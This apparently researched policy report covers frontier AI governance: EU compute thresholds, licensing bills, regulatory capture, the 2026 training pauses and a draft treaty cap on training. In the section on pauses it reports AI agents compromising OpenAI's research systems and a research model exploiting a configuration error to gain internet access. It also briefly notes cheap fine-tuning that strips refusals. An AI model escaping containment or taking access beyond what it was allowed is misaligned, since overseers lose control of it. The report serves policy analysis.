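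If it did work, the inference used along the way would count as training compute under the AI Act. Ord worries that a company could make a lot of progress in private first, because he reads the threshold as requiring oversight only once a developer puts the model on the European market. In legal work cited by *Beyond Training*, Pistillo reads the Act as covering internal use too, with narrow exceptions, but *Beyond Training* adds that the practical side of those duties is undeveloped.

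The guidelines also cover ordinary distillation. DLA Piper says that a developer who distils a model trained with more than 10^23 FLOP must count that model's compute when deciding whether the smaller model is general-purpose. Similar accounting for the 10^25 threshold would close most of the gap for companies that distil their own models. It would be much less effective where a company trains on a competitor's chatbot answers, because that company may not know how much compute the competitor used and has good reason not to disclose the practice.

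### When someone modifies a model

Developers can also start from someone else's model. *Beyond Training*, again citing other researchers' work, lists several ways to reach high capability while staying under a compute threshold: fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models, and expanding a trained model into a larger one. The Act therefore needs a rule for when a modified model counts as a new model with a new provider, the Act's term for the company responsible for a model.

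The European Commission sets the threshold for modifications at one third of the original model's training compute and expects very few modifications to cross it. Llama 3.1-405B took 3.8 x 10^25 FLOP to train, so a third is about 1.3 x 10^25. A company could therefore train Llama further with 10^25 FLOP, enough for a model trained from scratch to reach the systemic-risk threshold, and still fall below the threshold for modifications. Even a company that crosses it has lighter duties than the original developer, mostly to document what it changed.

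DLA Piper objects that a third of the compute is far too high a threshold for signalling changed capability. The firm has seen fine-tuning on fairly small datasets quickly and materially change what open-weight models can do, using far less than a third of the compute. It reads the figure as a presumption within a case-by-case test, which would let regulators act on smaller modifications, but the Commission's own summary makes it sound more like a fixed cut-off.

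Many developers keep their training compute secret. Under the Commission's guidelines, a modifier who can neither find out nor estimate the original model's compute uses a third of the relevant threshold instead, or about 3.3 x 10^24 FLOP for a systemic-risk model and 3.3 x 10^22 for any other general-purpose model. An apparently earlier version, described by the law firm Pinsent Masons, applied the 3.3 x 10^24 figure to systemic-risk models whatever the original's size. That version would have covered the hypothetical Llama project, which the final one leaves out because Llama's training compute is known. Neither version covers somebody who uses little compute to fine-tune away a model's refusals, a change that may matter more for misuse than any gain in general capability.

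### Possible repairs

The simplest way to keep a compute threshold current is to review it on a schedule. Ansari reports that Erben and colleagues recommend raising the European threshold to 10^26 and then reviewing it periodically. The increase would exempt many models that now look harmless, but it would not cover capable models trained with little compute, and it would let small, efficient models use ten times more compute before the threshold applied. Periodic review is the more useful half of the proposal, since regulators could also use it to lower the threshold or add another.

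A relative threshold would update automatically as training runs grow. Kumar and Manning consider a rule that covers every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far, and forecast that it would cover a steady 14 to 16 new models a year until 2028. With Grok 4 as the largest run, the threshold would be 5 x 10^25 FLOP, which just includes GPT-4.5 on Epoch's estimate and excludes Llama 3.1-405B.

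A regulator could plan its staffing around such a rule, but a developer would have trouble planning its compliance, because its coverage would depend on competitors' training runs, which it may not know about. If one company trained a model with 5 x 10^27 FLOP, the threshold would rise to 5 x 10^26 FLOP and exempt nearly every other company, even though their models would be just as dangerous as before.

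The one-year test in *Frontier AI Auditing* is also relative, but it compares capability instead of compute, so it catches efficient models like DeepSeek's. Its weakness is that the number of systems it covers depends on the pace of progress. Very few systems reach the bar when progress is slow, because last year's best is then nearly as good as this year's, and a great many reach it when progress is fast. A general capability test also misses specialised models, so *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests adding separate thresholds for particular kinds of risk.

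Tests of absolute capability come closest to measuring danger, as long as the testers give the model plenty of inference compute. The AI Act already allows for such tests above and below its compute threshold. The developer of a model above 10^25 FLOP can argue that it doesn't pose systemic risk, though DLA Piper stresses that the argument has to rest on the model's capabilities and that safeguards don't count. Below the threshold, the European Commission can designate a model using criteria that include capability tests, user numbers and access to tools. These provisions can correct mistakes about individual models, but the Commission can designate a dangerous model only if someone has noticed it.

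Ord describes a two-tier compromise. The law would cover every model with over 10^26 FLOP of pre-training, and models above a lower threshold, perhaps 10^24, if they were trained to use large amounts of inference. This would cover DeepSeek-R1-0528, at about 3 x 10^24 FLOP. It might not cover the original Kimi K2, which used about as much compute but did not reason at length before answering. Ord warns that the second tier would blur the clear line that makes compute thresholds easy to apply.

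Tests based on revenue or research spending avoid having to decide which computing operations count. Ord thinks hidden progress inside companies strengthens the case for regulating developers, as Ball and Ramakrishnan proposed, and notes that California already combines compute with revenue. A revenue test would miss a laboratory with no products, however powerful its models are, but a spending test would still cover it. Neither test adjusts for falling costs. If matching last year's best model costs a tenth as much this year, a company can do it while spending well below a $1 billion trigger.

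The most promising approach seems to be combining a spending test for the leading developers with capability-based designation for efficient models from everyone else. The spending test would cover the companies most likely to produce something unforeseen, however they divide compute between training and inference. But to find the efficient models, a regulator would have to test models that nobody had reported to it, which is much more work than reading notifications.

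### Who can change the number

The Commission had not changed its figure by the summer of 2026. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, which shows the law as of 27 July 2026, including that month's wider amendments to the Act, still lists 10^25.

The Commission can already change the threshold, so a lack of power doesn't explain the delay. It would do so by delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states object. It can raise or lower the number, or add further thresholds or benchmarks. Under the Act, it "shall" do so when necessary to reflect the state of the art, which Pinsent Masons reads as a statutory duty. But the Act sets no date or formula, so the Commission largely decides for itself when a change is necessary.

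In July 2025, Bertuzzi (2025) reported that the European Commission would brief member states that September on plans to update the AI Act's compute threshold. France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies, and experts including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) describes an internal note that listed a review of the threshold among the year's priorities but gave less priority to the criteria for systemic risk. By April 2026, the Commission still hadn't committed to a change. In the year after Bertuzzi's report, the compute needed for a given capability probably fell by at least a factor of three.

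There is also more pressure to raise the threshold than to lower it. Companies just above it know they are affected and can lobby, while most people who would benefit from testing small, efficient models don't know that they would. Even a well-run revision procedure may therefore exempt harmless models above the threshold more readily than it extends coverage to dangerous ones below it.

Under S.B. 53, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year, starting in 2027, whether to update the law's definitions, including the compute threshold, but the legislature must pass any change. Ord points out that California couldn't switch to a capability-based trigger under the law as written, whereas the Commission could. Still, the annual recommendation means the department must at least publish an assessment on a known date.

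A federal bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would require Congress to pass a joint resolution before a new definition took effect, which takes both chambers and normally the president's signature. This would protect companies from an agency that might keep expanding its own authority. But a resolution could easily take longer than the seven months to two years in which the training compute needed for a given capability falls from 10^26 operations to 10^25.

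California has a deadline but lacks the Commission's ability to act quickly, and the Commission has no deadline. A law could give an agency both by requiring it to review the threshold every year and explain any decision to leave it unchanged, and by letting it change the threshold subject to a legislative veto. Developers would be somewhat less certain about which rules will apply to a model they are planning, but a short notice period before each change would remove most of that added uncertainty.

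## Licensing frontier developers and the incumbent-capture objection

A threshold only determines which developers a law covers. The strictest requirement the law can then impose is that they get permission before they act, which is what people usually mean by licensing. But in AI policy, people use the word for four arrangements that give a government very different amounts of power.

Registration requires a developer to tell the government who it is, and perhaps pay a fee. An official checks that the form is complete but doesn't assess safety. Under a developer licence, the government assesses the company, including its security, staff and testing procedures. A company that passes can release models until it loses the licence. Under model approval, the regulator decides on each model separately, and the developer can't release it (or, in stricter versions, train it) until the regulator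 agrees. Under a halt power, the developer can release any model unless the government finds a reason to stop it.

Approval and a halt power differ most when nobody knows whether a model is dangerous, because approval keeps the model off the market while a halt power leaves it on. The AI Kill Switch Act is an example of a halt power. Broadband Breakfast reports that the Department of Homeland Security could order a slowdown or shutdown after a covered incident, with penalties of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. Approval should do better against hazards nobody has foreseen, but only if the regulator can refuse a model for reasons that weren't listed in advance.

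### One model through an approval regime

Suppose a company plans to train a model with 3 x 10^26 operations in a country that requires approval for each model. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) sketches most of the steps such a regime would need.

The company applies for a license before training starts. It submits a safety case, a structured argument that the training run is acceptably safe, like those nuclear plant operators have to write. The case covers the abilities the company expects, how it will protect the weights, and how it will test the model. Belfield suggests that regulators might eventually approve the run itself, as they do for rocket launches. Before training, regulators can judge security fairly well but can't judge danger nearly as well, because training compute is a poor guide to which new abilities a model will have.

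Testing starts once a model exists. Suppose testers find that the model gives a biologist help she couldn't have found elsewhere with growing a virus, and that it sometimes confidently gives hospital doctors wrong doses. They found both problems because somebody thought to test for them. Even a regulator with a mandate to judge safety as a whole has to work from a list of hazards at this stage, since nobody can write a test for danger in general.

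The regulator's decision depends on how the law defines safety. If the law lists biological weapons but not medical errors, the regulator can refuse to license a model because of the first risk but not the second, even if the medical errors would kill more people. If the law only requires the model to be "acceptably safe", the regulator can consider both. It then has to decide how many deaths, at what probability, are acceptable and what benefits would justify that risk. Developers can't easily predict this decision, and courts have few criteria for reviewing it.

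The regulator would probably approve the model with conditions. The company might have to run a classifier on biology questions, warn hospitals about doses, and keep the weights on its own servers. Belfield also mentions further tests and more fine-tuning. Most conditions target a particular hazard because they have to tell the developer what to do, so even a general approval regime imposes many hazard-specific safeguards.

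Suppose that six months later, users find a way past the classifier and the regulator withdraws approval. If the model runs only on the company's servers, the company can switch it off that day, but if the company has released the weights, other people will still have copies. Permission to release weights is therefore the one decision the regulator can't reverse, and it should require stronger evidence than the others.

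### From Altman's testimony to the AI Risk Evaluation Act

In May 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license AI work above a certain level of capability and be able to revoke licences. Two months later, *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung et al., 2023) proposed a fuller scheme of safety standards, registration and reporting to show officials what developers were doing, and ways to enforce compliance, which might include a licence to deploy frontier models.

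Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, took up part of this idea in autumn 2025 with the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, the Department of Energy would test models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Developers would have to hand over code, training data and weights on request. A developer that released a model, including as open source, without complying would pay at least $1 million a day.

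As Biometric Update describes the bill, developers would have to take part in the testing before releasing a model, but there is no pass mark. The requirement therefore stops short of model approval, and a developer that handed over everything could apparently release a model that had done badly. Within 360 days, the department would have to use its test results to recommend a permanent system of oversight, which could include licensing. It would also have to suggest what to do if the tests showed that artificial superintelligence was likely, with options up to and including nationalisation.

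The bill's list of hazards is unusually broad, covering loss of control, weaponisation by foreign adversaries, threats to critical infrastructure, "scheming behavior", and serious damage to civil liberties and competition. It is so broad that it comes close to a general safety standard. It also has much the same weakness, because testers have no agreed way to measure how far a model erodes civil liberties.

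### The FRONTIER Act

The bill that has attracted the most attention in 2026, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), does not include a licence for developers. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in July. It sorts developers into three tiers, each with its own duties and those of the tiers above it in the table.

| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties |
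|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun training, a model above 10^26 operations | Publish a report with each new model; report serious incidents within 72 hours |
| Large frontier developer | Also has over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years | Register every year and pay a fee; publish and follow a safety framework; hire an auditor every year |
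| Very large frontier developer | Also has over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years | Hire a licensed verifier, which reports at least every six months |

A large developer must register to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model, but it only has to provide names, addresses, owners and contacts, and the bill gives officials no ground for refusing a complete form. Verifiers, by contrast, need a licence. To grant one, the Commerce Department must find that the verifier is independent of the AI industry and that its methods are adequate. The department must revoke the licence if the models the verifier approved turn out not to be safe enough, unless the verifier had caught the problem and the developer ignored it.

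When a verifier finds a weakness, it recommends corrections. The developer has two weeks to describe its response, and the verifier has another week to say whether that response is adequate. The bill doesn't directly require the developer to make the corrections, though Commerce's regulations might. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that developed and promotes this model of licensed verifiers, welcomed the bill but wants the government to have more tools for closing gaps before a catastrophe is imminent.

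Once a catastrophe is imminent, the Commerce Secretary can suspend a model's development, release or internal use. An order made under this power would run as follows:

- A provisional order takes effect when the developer receives it, and lapses after 45 days at most.
- The developer has 10 days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary has 30 days from the request to decide.
- A final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it by making a new finding.
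- Except on constitutional grounds, courts can't review the provisional order until there is a final one.

The power extends to models that a company uses only internally. Unlike the Kill Switch Act, it could therefore apply to an unreleased model like the one in the Hugging Face breach, if the danger were great enough. It also covers models that someone later trains largely on the suspended model's outputs. But the order binds only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and anyone who knowingly acts with them, so it wouldn't bind a stranger who had already downloaded the weights.

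The FRONTIER Act combines a general judgement of safety with a list of hazards. A verifier asks whether a model's benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Any benefit counts, but a risk counts only if it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion in damage. The harm must also come from the model helping with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping human control. In the example above, the virus could count, but the wrong doses almost certainly wouldn't. A verifier could therefore conclude that a model's medical benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk without counting the patients who might die from wrong doses.

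Two details also make the bill's tiers a poorer guide to risk. A company counts as large only if it passes both the revenue test and the spending test, so a laboratory that spent $20 billion on a powerful model but sold nothing would stay in the lowest tier. Commerce may also raise the thresholds for compute, revenue and spending but not lower them. It could therefore exclude harmless models above the compute threshold, but it could not include dangerous models below it, even as the compute needed for a given capability falls by at least a factor of three a year.

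The bill would also make its halt power the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophe. Officials have already stopped models by other means. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* reports that Anthropic suspended access to two models for nearly three weeks in June 2026 because of export controls. The FRONTIER Act would prevent officials from using export controls this way because of an imminent catastrophe. That would protect developers from improvised orders but leave the government with fewer options if the halt power proved too slow.

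Congress has passed neither bill. LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists the FRONTIER Act as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported that Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November. That month Trahan published an outline of a revised version that would leave stronger state laws in force, but Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reported at the end of November that there was still no full text.

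Both bills will lapse unless they pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and their sponsors would then have to reintroduce them in the next one. Democrats will control both chambers of that Congress, by 259 to 173 or more in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to Lau and colleagues. Neither majority is large enough to override a veto, and AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) describes a president who has encouraged the industry to police itself. The accord he signed with six technology executives in September is voluntary.

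### How far drug approval is a fair model

People who want model approval often point to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The comparison is attractive because a company has to show the FDA that its drug is safe and effective, not just that it avoids a short list of harms. An unexpected side effect counts as much as an expected one. Companies also have a strong reason to produce evidence, because they can't sell the drug without approval.

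Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, conclude that FDA-style regulation would fit frontier AI badly if governments simply copied it, partly because the regulated product is hard to define. A pill contains the same molecule after approval, but a developer may fine-tune its model, connect it to new tools or give it more inference compute. The same problem arises on a smaller scale under the FRONTIER Act, since Commerce would have to write rules for when a modified model needs a new report.

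A drug also has a stated use, so the FDA can weigh its side effects against what the patient stands to gain. It can accept severe side effects in a cancer drug that it would never accept in a headache pill. A general-purpose model has thousands of uses, and a regulator has no obvious way to weigh the combined benefits of better coding, homework help and medical advice against a small chance of a pandemic.

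Carpenter and Ezell also point to deep uncertainty about what harms AI might cause. Researchers running drug trials deal with uncertainty by counting side effects. If none of 3,000 patients has a particular side effect, they can be about 95% confident that it affects fewer than one patient in 1,000, because 0.999^3000 is about 0.05. Counting works poorly for catastrophes, because testers would need about three million typical conversations without a failure to be equally confident that it happens less than once in a million conversations. Even then, typical conversations wouldn't represent those of an attacker, who will keep rewording his question until something works.

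Harm from a model can also spread to people who never used it. A bad drug mostly hurts the people who take it, so patients in a trial are a reasonable sample of those at risk. But the victims of an engineered virus wouldn't appear in any trial of the model that helped make it. A regulator therefore has to choose which of the model's abilities to test and infer the danger from the results. This mostly removes the main advantage of the FDA's approach, which is that the regulator doesn't need to name the harm in advance.

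Aviation may be a slightly better comparison, since regulators certify aircraft partly by analysing how they could fail. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, reports that Anthropic proposed a testing regime modelled on aviation's in June 2026, with the government able to block or reverse releases that fail. But nobody yet understands large AI models as well as aircraft engineers understand how a wing breaks, and Khan notes that loss of control has no accepted measurement.

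### Who gains from a licence

George Stigler's *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) argues that industries usually acquire regulation and that it operates mainly for their benefit. Control over entry is especially valuable to them because it keeps out competitors. The few companies that gain a lot from such a rule lobby hard for it, while the losses are spread across millions of customers, few of whom notice.

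Frontier AI seems prone to this kind of capture, even if every official is honest. A regulator needs people who know how to test the most advanced models, and most of those people work for the companies that build them. Under OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint for federal law, the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) would develop key tests with the companies it was evaluating. Khan warns that an agency that keeps updating its standards is always open to influence from whoever has the most technical expertise. The standards could easily come to describe what the leading laboratories already do, so those laboratories would comply at little cost while a newcomer with different methods would have to rebuild its product.

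The investment firm a16z makes the market-entry part of this argument when it complains about start-ups' legal costs. But Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group, is worried about weak rules. According to Biometric Update, she has repeatedly warned that the largest companies' agendas could shape federal policy, and has called for resisting their deregulatory "wish lists". Both object to capture, but a16z's objection suggests imposing fewer duties, while West's suggests more.

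### Costs and lobbying

There are few good figures on the cost of compliance. Belfield asserts that it would be a small fraction of the cost of developing a frontier model but gives no estimate. If audits, verification and the staff to handle them hypothetically cost $20 million a year, they would add 0.6% to the annual spending of a company at the FRONTIER Act's top threshold (about $3.3 billion), 6% at the middle threshold (about $333 million) and 20% for a start-up spending $100 million. Belfield's claim therefore probably holds for the largest developers but not for the companies a16z has in mind.

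Delay could hurt a newcomer more than fees would. If approval takes three months, an established company can keep selling its existing models, but a start-up whose only model is under review has nothing to sell. Licensing would still not be the main obstacle to entry, since a frontier developer already needs a great deal of money for chips. But Khan's comparison with a tollbooth seems fair. Under OpenAI's blueprint, a start-up would have to go through audits and evaluations just as it tried to enter the frontier tier, and the blueprint does not specify where that tier begins or who would pay for them.

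Altman's request for licences in 2023 fits Stigler's theory well, because OpenAI was then the market leader. More recent proposals from OpenAI and Anthropic fit it less well, because they would do little to keep a competitor out. OpenAI's 2026 blueprint requires an evaluation before release, but the evaluator can't block the model, and the developer can release it if the evaluator misses a deadline. Anthropic's later draft bill would allow only a federal judge to suspend a model.

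Companies have pushed more consistently for a single federal rule in place of state laws. Both of those proposals would override some state laws on frontier AI. Hendrix (2026) reports in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* that two software and technology trade groups supported the June draft that the FRONTIER Act grew out of, while the AFL-CIO, the main American union federation, was among the groups that criticised its limits on state law. Another trade group, CCIA, estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. Broadband Breakfast points out that $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, a figure that rests on CCIA's own assumptions.

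Judging by this record, the industry seems to want light, uniform rules more than protection from new competitors. The record doesn't settle anyone's motives, and light rules can still favour incumbents, but it suggests that weak enforcement is currently a bigger danger than barriers to entry. In aviation, for example, the Federal Aviation Administration let Boeing's own employees do much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX. Two of the planes crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people.

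### What the usual remedies leave out

Size exemptions are the most direct answer to the problem of fixed costs. The FRONTIER Act addresses that problem reasonably well, because a start-up in the lowest tier mainly has to publish reports and disclose incidents. But an exemption doesn't reduce large companies' influence over the rules, and may even increase it, since exempt companies have less reason to lobby.

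Open rule-making makes that influence easier to see. Khan wants any agency that revises binding standards to consult the public and explain each change, and the FRONTIER Act requires the normal federal procedure for doing so. Outsiders with the expertise to notice could then object if a draft standard closely matched one company's methods. But the bill gives Commerce only 180 days to write its first rules, which would press officials to borrow from what the laboratories have already written.

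The FRONTIER Act protects companies from unfair treatment by letting a court set aside a final halt order that is arbitrary or unlawful. A Secretary who wanted to help an incumbent by suspending its competitor would have to defend the evidence for the order. But a captured regulator is more likely to do nothing, and the bill gives the public no way to make the Secretary issue an order.

Independent verifiers reduce the government's reliance on developers' own tests, but each developer chooses and hires its verifier. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid credit-rating agencies to rate their mortgage securities, and the agencies gave top ratings to many that later failed. The FRONTIER Act has several protections against this, including conflict-of-interest rules, a yearly government report on the verifiers' independence, and a power for Commerce to order extra assessments. However, it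 also shields verifiers from lawsuits over catastrophes unless they commit wilful misconduct.

Fathom expects competition between verifiers to improve their methods. That could happen if Commerce reliably revoked the licences of careless ones. But Khan counts only about five frontier laboratories, so losing one client could cost a verifier a large part of its income, while the catastrophe that would expose bad work may never come or may come only once. The verifier would therefore face pressure to be lenient far more often than pressure to be strict. Khan suggests that government-run assessments could be faster and more independent. A cheaper change would be for Commerce to assign the verifiers and pay them from a fee on developers. Both changes would stop companies from choosing a lenient verifier but wouldn't help if the companies had captured Commerce itself.

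## Pauses and caps on AI training

A licensing regime works only if somebody can judge whether a model is safe enough to train or release. Most people who want to pause AI training doubt that anyone can do this yet, so they would stop or slow development until somebody can. Their proposals take four main forms.

| Proposal | What stops | Who decides | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary stop | Whatever the developer chooses, such as one training run | The developer | The developer's own judgement |
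| Conditional stop | Work that has shown a sign of danger | The developer, or a regulator with legal power | A repair, or evidence that the danger was not real |
| Coordinated slowdown | Nothing completely, but leading developers improve models more slowly | Competing developers, perhaps with a government's permission | Safety work catching up with capability |
| Treaty cap | Training above a set amount of compute in every member country | Governments | Governments agreeing that it is safe to go on |

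A voluntary stop and a conditional stop differ mainly in what starts them. OpenAI has committed to slowing or stopping whenever it finds that continuing would pose an unacceptable safety risk, though it decides what is unacceptable. The FRONTIER Act's suspension orders are also conditional stops, but the Commerce Secretary would make that decision.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic stopped in 2026

OpenAI's first pause followed the Hugging Face breach. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, the company shut down a service it used for training on 20 July, after discovering that AI agents had compromised its research systems. It also stopped running frontier models on its research computers wherever they could execute code or use tools with access to the internet. OpenAI wrote that it fairly quickly restored a more limited way to execute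 code, then reviewed its projects one by one to decide which could safely resume.

OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that other research and product work continued. The largest planned reinforcement-learning run stayed on hold longer. In a statement quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI took a two week break from training new models*, OpenAI said it first wanted more evidence of alignment, meaning that its models pursue their developers' intended aims. The new security measures add about 20% to the computing needed for parts of training. Over time, this may slow OpenAI more than the pause did, and its competitors don't have to adopt the same measures.

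In September, a research model exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access. As a result, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, according to The Hans India's *OpenAI resumes AI training without live internet*. During those 11 days, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its closed research environments, and it fixed the flaws they found before restarting. It now trains frontier models without internet access and gives them stored copies of web pages instead.

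OpenAI appears to have decided on its own that these repairs were good enough. Earlier in the year, METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, had found other weaknesses in its internal systems. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI told the two organisations it had patched the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but that they had not verified this.

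UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that on 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a voluntary delay of at least six weeks, from November to January, in pre-training the company's next flagship model. He said that no incident had caused the delay and that Anthropic wanted to meet a higher safety standard first. Dozens of engineers have moved from improving capabilities to safety, security and compliance, and over 100 more employees are following. Smaller research projects continue, and Amodei admits they will make up for some of the delay. Anthropic will wait beyond January if its security still falls short.

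These pauses were costly for the companies but short compared with the pace of the field. If the largest training run grows fourfold a year, it grows by only about 17% in six weeks. OpenAI's stops also began after agents had got out, and a policy of pausing after an incident gives no protection against a hazard whose first incident is catastrophic.

### The call for a coordinated slowdown

If one AI company stops training and its competitors don't, it may lose customers to them. Employees of frontier AI companies addressed this problem in *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), a letter that 1,386 of them have signed. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development, but they did not ask for a pause.

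Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed, but The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* describes considerable disagreement among the signatories. John Schulman of Thinking Machines would prefer the companies to design the tools voluntarily before the government intervenes. Danny Sawyer of Google thinks deliberate pacing could do more harm than good, but signed because he prefers a plan to a panicked response in a crisis.

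Amodei published an essay on 12 September calling for a slowdown. He wanted developers to take enough time to make each model safe and to let outside evaluators confirm that they had, according to Constantin (2026) in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down*. Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* says his plan starts with independent reviewers inside each company, then moves to common safety standards among companies in democratic countries, and eventually to global agreements. Anthropic immediately committed to the reviewers. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reports that the four biggest labs endorsed a slower pace within nine hours.

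Competitors that agree to hold back their products may break antitrust law, so Amodei also asked the US government to mediate or permit talks about such agreements. WKAR's *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* (2026) reports that within about two weeks, four consumers had sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, alleging that the companies had illegally agreed to slow AI down.

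Smaller developers objected too. According to WKAR, David Bellamy of the UAE-backed Institute of Foundation Models argued that an industry-wide freeze would let whoever has the best model today dominate the market. A rule that slows everyone equally does preserve the leaders' advantage, but a fixed cap on training compute lets other developers catch up to the cap.

President Trump refused to support a slowdown, mainly because he feared losing ground to China. The Democrats' new majorities are too small to override his veto. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast and favours a slowdown, guesses that getting the missing votes would take another shock at least as big as the Hugging Face breach. Public opinion alone hasn't been enough, although he cites polling in which 67% of Americans think AI is advancing too quickly and 2% too slowly.

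In his second essay, on 30 November, Amodei asked for federal legislation because voluntary measures would not bind every company. Under his proposal, developers would have to assess risks before each new training run, and a regulator could ban the release of a model it found too dangerous. Hours later, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than humans an AI could become. This would limit capability directly, but regulators would need a way to measure intelligence above the human level.

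### The MIRI draft treaty

A treaty cap is the most ambitious of the four proposals. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) is an early draft that draws on the nuclear non-proliferation and chemical weapons treaties. In November 2025, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, published a detailed design, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). They aim to stop anyone from building AI that far exceeds people at every kind of thinking, and they expect the halt to last until researchers know how to align such a system, which could take decades.

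The draft by Scher and colleagues would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the European threshold. They estimate that DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 x 10^24 FLOP to train, so it would have been illegal. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and could use only techniques on an approved list. Smaller runs would need no permission. Scher and colleagues set the cap this low because nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous, and because better algorithms will make later models trained with the same compute more capable.

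People could keep using existing models. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above 10^24 FLOP, and many have open weights that nobody can take back. The draft therefore caps further training of existing models at 10^23 FLOP.

It also requires owners to put any cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 AI chips in a monitored facility within 120 days. Sixteen of these chips cost about $500,000 in 2025. Running at half their rated speed with low-precision arithmetic, they perform about 1.6 x 10^16 operations per second. They would reach 10^22 operations in about a week and 10^24 in two years, so someone with a small unmonitored cluster could do minor training but not easily break the cap.

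Capping compute alone would not stop progress, because researchers would keep finding ways to train more capable models with less compute. The draft therefore also bans research that would make general-purpose training much more efficient, allow training to be spread across unmonitored sites, or improve AI chips. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, could continue if it didn't advance general capability. Scher and colleagues dislike restricting research but consider it necessary, partly because progress can come in jumps. They cite an estimate that the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2.

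### How states would check on each other

The United States and China would each verify compliance separately, using their own intelligence services and everything the treaty's technical body collects. Every country would update its register of clusters every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving AI chips. Inspectors at the data centres could use cameras, measure power use, and rerun a sample of declared work to see whether the results match. They could also require slow connections between chips. Training requires chips to exchange far more data than inference does, so a company with slow connections could run an existing model but not train a new one.

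To enforce the research ban, governments would have to monitor people. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff, few enough for governments to interview many of them and track where they work. Whistleblowers could claim asylum abroad. A few people developing a new method on ordinary computers would still be very hard to find.

The problem of hidden chips is easier to measure. The table combines Scher and colleagues' judgements about detection with the time each cluster would need at the speed assumed above.

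| Hidden H100s | Can other states find them? | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Probably difficult | 4 months | 32 years |
| 1,000 | Unclear | 12 days | 3 years |
| 10,000 | Probably | 1 day | 4 months |
| 100,000 | Easily | 3 hours | 12 days |

A country could probably hide enough chips to break the treaty's cap, but would have trouble hiding enough to quickly match the largest training runs of 2025, such as Grok 4's. Each improvement in training efficiency reduces the number of chips it would need to hide to train a model as capable as those.

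Under the draft, a country that suspects another of a violation can request a challenge inspection, with access within 24 hours. But the inspection needs the consensus of an Executive Council whose first members are the United States and China, so either could apparently block an inspection of its own sites. The other would then have to rely on its own intelligence and the threat of force. The draft allows sanctions, sabotage and, as a last resort, military strikes on data centres, and asks members not to retaliate. It is hard to believe a nuclear power would comply after an attack on its territory.

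Better hardware could reduce the need for inspectors, but Ansari finds that the tools a treaty needs most are the least mature. Chips with built-in meters that count operations would take between 18 months and four years to develop, then another four years to become widespread. Software can already recognise AI training from a data centre's activity with 95% accuracy, but nobody has systematically tested it against an operator trying to disguise the training.

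### Why a cap could cover unnamed hazards

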